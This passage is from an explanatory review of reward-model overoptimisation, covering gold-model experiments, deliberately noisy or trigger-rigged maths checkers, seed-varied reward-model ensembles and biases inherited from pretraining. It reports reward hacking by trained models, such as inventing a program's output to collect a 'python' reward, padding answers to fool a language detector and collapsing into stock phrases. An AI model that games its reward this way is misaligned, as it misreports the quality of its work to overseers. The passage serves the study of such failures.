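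Errors that the gold model shares with the proxies also go undetected. Gao and colleagues name this as a limitation, since reward models tend to have correlated errors. Their gold model and all their proxies were versions of GPT-3, so an inherited error would have appeared in both scores and been counted as quality. The newer experiment is better designed in this respect because its gold model and proxies come from different families.

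A gold model also cannot show where human raters make mistakes, because the experiment treats its scores as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If a gold model had made the same mistake as the raters, the experiment would have counted this as a success.

A sample from the experiment shows how the gold model's scores can differ from a person's judgement. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the fairly small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, which is correct and received a gold reward of 0.48. Among a hundred, it ranked a description of a tornado highest, with a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it ranked a definition of a pothole highest, and that answer received a gold reward of 0.55, more than the sponge.

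## Random and systematic errors introduced on purpose

The gold reward curves show that quality falls, but not which errors cause the fall. A more direct method is to start from a correct reward, add errors of a chosen kind and see what effect they have. Researchers can work out much of the effect of random noise mathematically. To study other errors, they have deliberately introduced them into programs that check answers to maths problems.

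### What independent noise predicts

If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, the rule for regressional Goodhart also applies to gains over the base policy, so the true gain is the proxy gain times $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z))$. If $X$ and $Z$ both have a standard deviation of 1, the proxy score has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the gain in quality is half the proxy gain. Best-of-16 then raises the average score by 2.50 and average quality by 1.25, whereas a noiseless score would raise quality by 1.77. Best-of-1,000 raises the average score by 4.58 and average quality by 2.29.

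Quality keeps rising because very large errors are rare under a normal distribution. A score of 6 could come from a quality of 3 and an error of 3, or from a quality of 0 and an error of 6. Normal densities shrink as $e^{-z^2/2}$, so the two combinations have weights of $e^{-9}$ and $e^{-18}$, and the first is about 8,100 times as likely. A higher score is therefore evidence of both higher quality and a larger error. Gao and colleagues prove that the rule also holds approximately when the errors are confined to a narrow range instead of being normally distributed.

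The rule does require the size of the errors to be unrelated to quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example in which it is not. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for very good and very bad answers, but has noise with a standard deviation of 2 for every answer whose quality lies between −1 and 1. At each level of quality the errors average zero. Yet working out the numbers shows that answers scoring at least 1 have an average quality of 0.74, those scoring at least 2 average 0.57, and those scoring at least 3 average 0.34. Most of the high scores belong to mediocre answers that got lucky. (At scores above about 4 the average creeps up again, towards 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, which seems to be a slip.)

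Kwa and colleagues prove that noise can't cause this kind of damage when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality also has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected quality grows without bound as the KL penalty is relaxed.

### Rare and enormous errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $z$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $z$ grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies are barely better than the base policy.

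A power law shows how this is possible. Let the chance of an error above $z$ be $z^{-3}$ for $z$ above 1, so that the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.87. The base policy gives an answer with an error above a million once in $10^{18}$ draws. Now take a policy that gives such answers once in 100,000 draws and otherwise behaves as before. Their average error is 1.5 million, so they raise the average reward by 15. The KL divergence is only about

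$$10^{-5} \times \log\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-18}} \approx 0.0003 \text{ nats}.$$

If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.024. Quality barely changes because 99,999 answers in 100,000 are the same as before, and the change would add very little to a KL penalty.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. An answer that turns up once in $10^{18}$ draws won't be sampled during training, so the policy would have to reach it through a series of more likely answers. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and that a bounded reward rules the problem out.

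They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they then searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and was extremely unlikely under the chat model. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain about 0.02 in average reward.

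This is decent evidence against catastrophic tails in those two models. It is indirect, because the researchers measured the reward and not its error, and they searched only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. They think the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell because error and quality are dependent, with the features that earn undeserved reward also making answers worse. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

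### Flipping rewards at random

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Rewards that are always 0 or 1 have no tails, so experiments with them can isolate the effect of an error's structure.

Suppose that the program wrongly accepts a share $\rho_+$ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho_-$ of right ones, at random. Right answers then earn $1 - \rho_-$ on average and wrong ones earn $\rho_+$, so the difference between them is

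$$J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-.$$

Random errors shrink this difference, $J$, without favouring any kind of answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes an analysis by Rad and colleagues that predicts slower learning when $J$ is positive, no learning when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative. Flipping 40% of all rewards leaves $J$ at 0.2.

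Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, deliberately introduced errors into the rewards used to train the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. They flipped the rewards for whole questions, so that every right answer to a flipped question earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1. The model began at about 5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. It peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and still reached 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. At 50%, where the reward carries no information, training failed. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model also worked with 40% flipped, though the model learned more slowly.

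Other models tolerated much less error in the rewards. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 dropped to 0% when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4. They attribute the difference to what the models had learned before this training. On their account, a strong model's wrong answers still contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm.

The effect of flips also depends on the training set-up and on whether individual answers or whole groups are flipped. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping individual answers would hardly affect the final result. According to Gupta and Joshi, however, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that flipping 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2. In runs by El Mansouri and colleagues with a fixed training length and a KL penalty,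 random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, though part of that may come from an unusual training setting.

Some of the apparent tolerance of noise in the best results may come from models having already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths version of the model that Lv and colleagues used, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on entirely random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

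Label errors can also be systematic. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) sampled 96 answers to each selected problem and labelled the model's most common wrong answer as correct. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the training labels were wrong in this way. Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had fitted the wrong answers. Each wrong answer applied to only one problem, so there was no general trick to learn.

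### A false reward for one word

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors that a model could exploit with a general trick. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. Training ran for 500 steps of 256 answers each, with four answers per problem, and an exact checker recorded true accuracy throughout. In some runs, the faulty checker used for training accepted any answer containing a chosen word. In others, it accepted near misses or rejected right answers written in a common format.

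| Error added to the checker | Qwen accuracy (%) | OLMo accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
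| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points. Accepting wrong answers that contained the word "python" lowered it by 85 points, although very few wrong answers contained it at the start.

Models rewarded for using the word "Certainly" put it at the start of their answers and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, while models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output without running it. One such answer gave about −33.05 for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756; the correct result is 79.637.

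The plateau follows from how the training algorithm uses rewards. It compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so one right answer among four scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Once all four answers contain "Certainly", they all earn 1, and the model has no differences to learn from. Qwen could still solve most of the problems after this training, however. Given sixteen attempts at each, it solved 90.0% at least once, compared with 91.0% after training with a correct checker and 4.0% after training with the "python" error.

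Wrongly rejecting answers did less lasting damage to accuracy but could still change behaviour. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Accuracy then recovered in both cases.

The overall error rate was a poor predictor of training results. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the checker that accepted near misses, so that it accepted only those above the right answer, or only those below. This checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. They attribute this to one-sided errors pushing the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

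### Which triggers do damage

To predict the damage, Egashira and colleagues measured what they call conditional advantage. Let $S_w$ be the set of the model's answers that contain a trigger $w$, and let $A^*(y)$ be answer $y$'s advantage according to the correct checker, meaning its reward minus the average for the same problem, divided by the standard deviation. Then

$$C(w) = \frac{1}{|S_w|} \sum_{y \in S_w} A^*(y).$$

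A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other answers, and a negative value means they tend to be worse. The researchers estimated this value for three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers before training. They then did 51 training runs, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
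|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 0.68 |

Common triggers that occurred with wrong answers caused collapse. With the trigger "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Rarer triggers that occurred with wrong answers died out because rewards for correct answers drove the model away from them. Triggers that occurred with right answers spread even when they were rare at first, and accuracy levelled off.

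Gupta and Joshi summarise this by saying that damage follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The original paper gives no such formula and treats the two as separate factors. The table supports separating them, because the trigger with the largest product caused only a plateau, and neither the product nor its absolute value orders the four outcomes correctly. The sign of the advantage largely determines the kind of damage, and the frequency determines whether a harmful trigger becomes established.

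The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned its false reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost normally. At 80%, they learned much more slowly, and Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the first result to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage is defined using only the correct checker, so the false reward's reliability can't change it. A more likely explanation is that a wrong answer with "python" earns an average of 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Doing the arithmetic correctly earns more on average once a model's accuracy passes that level, and both models get beyond 80% with a correct checker.

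The same error can also ruin one model without affecting another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the false reward had no effect on it, but the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model collapsed just as the smaller models had.

A conditional advantage measured before training may not last. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B only for using 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that", and ignored the answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 70.21%, nearly as high as with correct rewards, and then declined. The model had begun to reconsider its steps repeatedly until it hit the length limit, sometimes after finding the right answer. A penalty for repeated text didn't prevent this because the model kept varying its wording. The phrases accompanied good answers at their usual frequency, but the reward led the model to use them so often that its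 answers got worse.

In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a correct checker at one step in ten was enough to lift most plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse took one step in two. In most cases the model still produced the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the trigger.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

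Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a more general account of why some errors matter and others don't. They start from how reinforcement learning moves probability between answers. In the simplest case, where the answers share no features, each answer's logit (the number that the model turns into a probability) changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

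where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. An answer gains ground quickly only if it is both better rewarded than average and already fairly likely.

Two kinds of error are benign on this account. The first is giving an answer a wrong score that is below the policy's starting average, because the answer then loses probability. The exception is when that answer is the best one, since the policy then fails to learn it. The second is an error on a very unlikely answer, which has little effect, at least early in training. This second guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, so it doesn't protect a long run.

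Errors in the reward are harmful when they give a bad answer a higher reward than the best one, which is ordinary reward hacking. They can also be harmful when they give a bad answer only a middling reward, if the policy starts out more likely to give that answer than the best one. The policy then shifts to the bad answer and gets stuck there for a long time.

The same reasoning explains the beneficial errors. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The best answer's logit grows at a rate of $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.014$ and the mediocre one's at $0.30 \times 1.24 = 0.37$, about 26 times as fast. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the best answer's logit grows. Shang and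 colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is unlikely enough at the start.

The error is "beneficial" in that it speeds up learning, but it doesn't improve the best answer, and the proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a language model. A test with real models supports the mechanism. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb. When one constraint was much easier, giving half the reward for meeting either one could leave the model satisfying only the easy one, whereas rewarding only complete success let it learn both. When the two were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work. In some other runs, though, partial rewards succeeded where all-or-nothing rewards failed, so starting probabilities alone don't determine which scheme works better.

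### From checkers to learned reward models

The lesson that carries over best is that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of what optimisation will do. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 learned reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They adjusted the standard accuracy measure to exclude errors likely to be benign. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

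Lv and colleagues found that some inaccuracy in the reward model did little harm to the policy. They compared policies trained against reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate, with GPT-4o as the judge. The policy from the 85% model beat the one from the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one from the 65% model by a net 25%. The 65% model also gave less varied scores, so its errors may not fully explain the larger gap.

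Learned checkers also have triggers that nobody planted. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes training against a fine-tuned language model that judged maths answers. After about 450 steps, the judge's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's judgement, while those from a rule-based checker stayed close to it. Gupta and Joshi describe another case, in which a judge was susceptible to phrases that sound like the beginning of an argument, and 94% of the policy's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". Against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, so chance affects whether a policy finds an error at all.

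The plateaus probably carry over less well to learned reward models. They occur because a checker can't give more than 1, so a trigger that guarantees full reward removes any reason to improve. A learned reward model usually adds or subtracts points instead. If it gives a bonus for an opening compliment, a better answer with the compliment still scores higher than a worse answer with it, so quality can keep improving while the compliment spreads. The drawback of having no ceiling is that a policy can keep raising its score by making answers longer or more flattering, whereas a trigger such as the word "python" is either present or absent.

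A learned reward model's errors don't closely resemble random flips, because the model tends to give similar answers similar scores. Its mistakes therefore come in clusters that a policy can find. Randomness enters earlier, through the raters' labels, and much of it averages out, as it did with the noisy labels of Aouad and colleagues. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the flips reached the policy directly.

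Conditional advantage is also harder to measure, because it requires a correct checker, and most questions people ask a chatbot don't have one. Human judgements could replace the checker for a feature that someone already suspects, provided that the raters don't overrate the same feature. A planted error is specific to one checker by design, whereas a learned reward model's errors may or may not recur in the next model trained on the same comparisons.

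## Twenty-five reward models that differ only in their random seeds

One way to test whether a reward model's errors recur is to retrain it, changing only the random seed, which determines every chance element of training. An error that appears under every seed must come from something the models share, such as the comparisons or the text they learned language from, while an error that appears under one seed but not another is peculiar to that model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment at Google in *Helping or Herding?*, with twenty-five reward models at a time.

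### Equal accuracy, different choices

A reward model first learns language from a large body of general text (pretraining), then learns to score answers (fine-tuning). Eisenstein and colleagues varied the seed at both stages. They pretrained five copies of T5, an open Google language model, at each of three sizes. The pretraining seed determined a copy's starting weights and which sample of the same web text it saw. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave them twenty-five reward models per size.

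Two of the tasks reused existing human comparisons, of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues and of assistant dialogues from Bai and colleagues. In the third task, factual consistency, the policy summarised news articles and the reward model estimated whether the article supported the summary. This reward model had learned from statements labelled as supported or unsupported, not from preferences.

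The twenty-five models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data similar to their training data, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points depending on the task and model size. They differed more when each picked the best of sixteen new answers.

| Task and model size | Mean accuracy (%) | Same pick, same pretraining seed (%) | Same pick, different pretraining seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
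| Summaries, 220 million | 65.8 | 69.5 | 44.7 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3 | 65.1 | 39.4 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 66.7 | 62.0 | 40.6 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 68.5 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 69.2 | 54.7 | 43.6 |

Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time at every model size. They still agreed much more often than random picks would, which is about 6% of the time. Larger models were more accurate but did not agree more often.

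The scores suggest that only part of the disagreement was a harmless choice between almost equally good answers. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points higher than a random summary on average. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with other pretraining seeds. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared under models with other pretraining seeds, and more than half of that loss came from pretraining or its interaction with fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues' second reward model had the same pretraining as the first, so it would have missed many of the first model's errors.

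The reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on, especially under weak KL penalties. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this by sampling five summaries of each Reddit post from the policy every 2,000 training steps and checking how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Models with different pretraining seeds agreed least. All the models had learned similar judgements about ordinary summaries from the preference comparisons, but those comparisons didn't determine how to score the unusual summaries that the policy now wrote.

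### What averaging gained

If different reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one model scores too highly should get a lower score from the others. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore optimised against the combined score of an ensemble of five reward models. The models in a fine-tune ensemble share a pretraining seed and differ in their fine-tuning seeds, while those in a pretrain ensemble each have a different pretraining seed.

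A larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons evaluated the results. The table gives figures for ensembles that average their members' scores. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the chosen answer beat one from the base policy.

| | One model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-64, 3 billion: win rate | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, best-of-32, 3 billion: win rate | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
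| Helpfulness, reinforcement learning at $t = 20$, 220 million: reward | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Helpfulness, reinforcement learning at $t = 40$, 220 million: reward | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The gains under best-of-n were modest. The type of ensemble mattered more under reinforcement learning, which optimises harder. When the researchers doubled the optimisation strength, the evaluator's reward fell by 1.38 points with a single small reward model and by 1.46 with a fine-tune ensemble, but by only 0.53 with a pretrain ensemble. The fine-tune ensemble started ahead of the single model but deteriorated just as fast. With the two larger model sizes, pretrain ensembles showed no such fall at any strength the researchers tried.

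The method of combining the scores made little difference. The researchers also tried the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

These figures probably overstate how well all the methods work, because the evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the models it judged. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a large Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning. The T5 evaluator apparently shared some of the errors that the policies were exploiting.

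### Errors that averaging left in place

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for behaviour that had changed dramatically during training, and found several habits that the pretrain ensembles did not prevent.

On the helpfulness task, about half of the policy's answers were lists when it trained against the ensemble, and the same was true when it trained against three of the five members individually. Only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, and they were about as common among the answers that raters rejected as among those they preferred. The raters therefore showed no obvious preference for lists, and the experiment doesn't explain why the reward models gave them higher scores. It also shows that an error can survive averaging when most, but not all, of the members share it.

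On the Reddit task, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Here the comparisons do contain a hint of the cause. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries and copying, and training turned these preferences into large changes in behaviour.

When the reward was factual consistency, the summaries changed in the opposite way. They quickly became shorter and left out numbers, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any one of its members. This was probably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances of containing an error, and the reward did not measure whether the summary was informative. Ensembles also brought little improvement on this task, which the researchers attribute to all the models rewarding the same simple strategy.

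The reward models for the two summarisation tasks were fine-tuned from the same pretrained networks, yet one set gave higher scores to summaries that were too long and the other to summaries that were too short. A general bias towards length from pretraining can't explain both errors, so their direction must have come from what the models learned in fine-tuning.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest why the ensembles did not detect the errors. Ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, where the data are ambiguous. But they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, and so agree with one another.

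### A more favourable result

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They copied the design of Gao and colleagues, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to supply the labels. The five members of each ensemble had the same pretrained network and data, and differed only in the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs, the researchers also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

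They compared the mean with two more cautious rules. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest of the five scores. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the mean of the five scores and subtracts a multiple of their variance, so an answer loses reward when the members disagree about it.

With best-of-n, the gold reward never declined under either cautious rule, even at 12,500 answers per prompt. Ensembles improved the final gold reward over single models by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Optimising the plain mean did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Coste and colleagues point out that one member that badly overrates an answer can pull up the average. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times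 as large, which considerably reduced performance.

Coste and colleagues got these results from fine-tuning seeds alone, the weaker kind of ensemble in the Google experiment. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold model, so a mistake common to human raters could not count as an error. They trained policies for 3,000 steps, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000, roughly until the policies stopped changing. They also measured gold reward rather than specific behaviours, so a policy could have learned a formula without this showing in the main results. Nobody has run an experiment to separate these explanations.

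### The variance of an average

A short formula shows how much an ensemble can achieve. Suppose that each of $k$ reward models makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the summed errors then consists of $k$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

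$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

The term $\rho$ is the shared part, which doesn't depend on $k$. The individual part, $1-\rho$, shrinks as the ensemble grows.

With five models and $\rho = 0.5$, the variance is $0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6$ times that of a single model, compared with 0.2 times if the errors were independent. The five correlated models reduce the variance only as much as $1/0.6$, or about 1.7, independent ones would, and an unlimited number would reduce it only as much as two. In the earlier example of best-of-16 with equally good answers, a single model with $\sigma = 1$ overstated the quality of its pick by 1.77 points. Five models with this correlation would overstate it by 1.37, and infinitely many by 1.25.

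Averaging can make a shared bias easier to exploit. In the earlier example with compliments, a single model's one-point bonus raised the chance of picking a complimentary answer from 25% to about 67%. If five models all add the same point and their noise is independent, averaging cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.45 but leaves the bonus intact. The bonus then determines the choice more often, and the probability rises to about 97%. In KL-regularised training, averaging does not change how common compliments become, because their odds grow by a factor of $e^{tb}$ in either case.

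### Why agreement proves little

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) treats each reward model as an independent draw from a distribution, such as the distribution of models that different seeds would produce. Let $\bar r$ be the mean reward over that distribution. The paper proves that the gap in gold reward between the policy that is optimal for an ensemble of $n$ models and the policy that is optimal for $\bar r$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A large enough ensemble therefore removes overoptimisation if $\bar r$ is the gold reward, but if $\bar r$ is biased, the ensemble converges on the result of optimising the biased reward.

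The theorem assumes bounded rewards and a perfectly optimised policy, and the paper doesn't test ensembles experimentally. The theorem's bound is also very loose under strong optimisation. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case constant in the bound is $t\,e^{2t}$, or about five billion at $t = 10$, so the bound is no practical guide to how many models are enough.

A developer might hope to notice a shared error by watching how much the models disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this can't work. Write the score from model $j$ as

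$$r_j = q + s + u_j,$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $s$ is the shared error and $u_j$ is the model's individual error. Now add any amount $h$ to the quality and subtract it from the shared error. Every score stays the same. Suppose five models all score a list one point above an equally informative paragraph. Either lists really are a point better or all five models overrate them by a point, and no calculation on the scores can tell these cases apart.

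Disagreement between the models measures only the errors they don't share. With equal variances and no constant offsets between the models, its expected size is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(k-1)/k$, which is $\sigma^2$ minus the variance of the average error. For five models with $\rho = 0.5$, the average has an error variance of $0.6\sigma^2$ and the disagreement is $0.4\sigma^2$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the error variance rises to $0.92\sigma^2$ and the disagreement falls to $0.08\sigma^2$, so the models look much more reliable although their average is worse. Coste and colleagues' penalty for disagreement therefore has no effect on an error that all the models share.

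Detecting a shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality, such as human judgement or an exact checker. That measure has to be accurate, because Afrin and Shihab also show that random noise in it looks exactly like an error shared by all the models. This makes their own estimate that four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones harder to interpret, since their measure of quality was another learned model.

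They also ran a small test on school maths problems, where answers could be checked exactly. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each problem from a weak language model. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, although at least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37%. The mean did 2.8 percentage points better than a single reward model, and no more elaborate way of combining the scores reliably beat it.

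### Leanings inherited from the pretrained model

The pretraining runs at Google all drew on the same web text, so they can't show the effect of using pretrained models from different developers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

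Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and Gemma-based models to words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models had more communion than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, but the Gemma-based models had no agency words there.

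The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words, even before any instruction tuning. They then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped changing. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with either of the other families.

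This is good evidence that pretraining can set the direction of a reward model's leaning, because nothing else differed in the controlled runs. It is less clear whether the leaning is an error, since nobody knows how much raters would want a model to prefer love to freedom. Averaging an ensemble of Llama-based models would preserve the Llama leaning, while mixing model families might partly cancel it. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, documents another inherited preference, which is that reward models slightly favour text written by the language model they were built from, whichever preference data they were trained on.

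The evidence on political leanings is more mixed. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that three public reward models all scored left-leaning statements above matched right-leaning ones. To exclude the influence of raters' opinions, they trained new reward models directly on pretrained networks, using only true and false factual statements and removing the few that touched on politics. In 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the new model still leaned left. The lean was clear on topics such as labour unions and renewable energy, but reversed on taxes. They also tested whether telltale phrasing explained the lean, and found that it did in only one of the four datasets. They did not identify the lean's source.

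Some studies suggest that language models acquire their political leanings after pretraining, although pretraining is also a plausible source. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that three pretrained models gave survey answers near the political centre, while their instruction-tuned versions gave answers close to those of strong Democrats. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found a similar shift in three model families, but reports that pretrained models often answer such questions poorly, which makes their positions uncertain. However, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between models' political leanings and those of the data used after pretraining.

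These findings may be compatible. A pretrained model can represent the difference between left-wing and right-wing text without favouring either when it answers a survey. Fine-tuning for truthfulness or helpfulness could then reward something the model associates with one side. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the representation is separate from the opinions a model expresses. It identifies a direction in a Llama model's internal activity that distinguishes tweets by Republican politicians from tweets by Democratic ones, and argues that alignment training leaves this partisan structure intact. But no experiment has yet traced a reward model's political lean to its pretraining the way Christian and colleagues traced the preference for agency or communion.

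Reward models from different developers do share some leanings. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured how closely seven reward models matched the opinions of 60 demographic groups in American surveys. The order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was similar across the models, with an average correlation of 0.67 overall and 0.83 among groups defined by political party. Part of this agreement may be an artefact, because a group with divided opinions will look close to any reward model with only weak preferences.

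Reward models can also share some errors and differ in others within one subject. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models and examined five strong ones closely. These five tended to prefer sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but sentences that confirmed stereotypes about gender and profession. When only the pronoun in a sentence changed, however, some models favoured the female version and others the male one. Averaging the models' scores could reduce the preference for one pronoun, but it would not remove the shared preference for gender stereotypes.

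## Longer answers and other surface features

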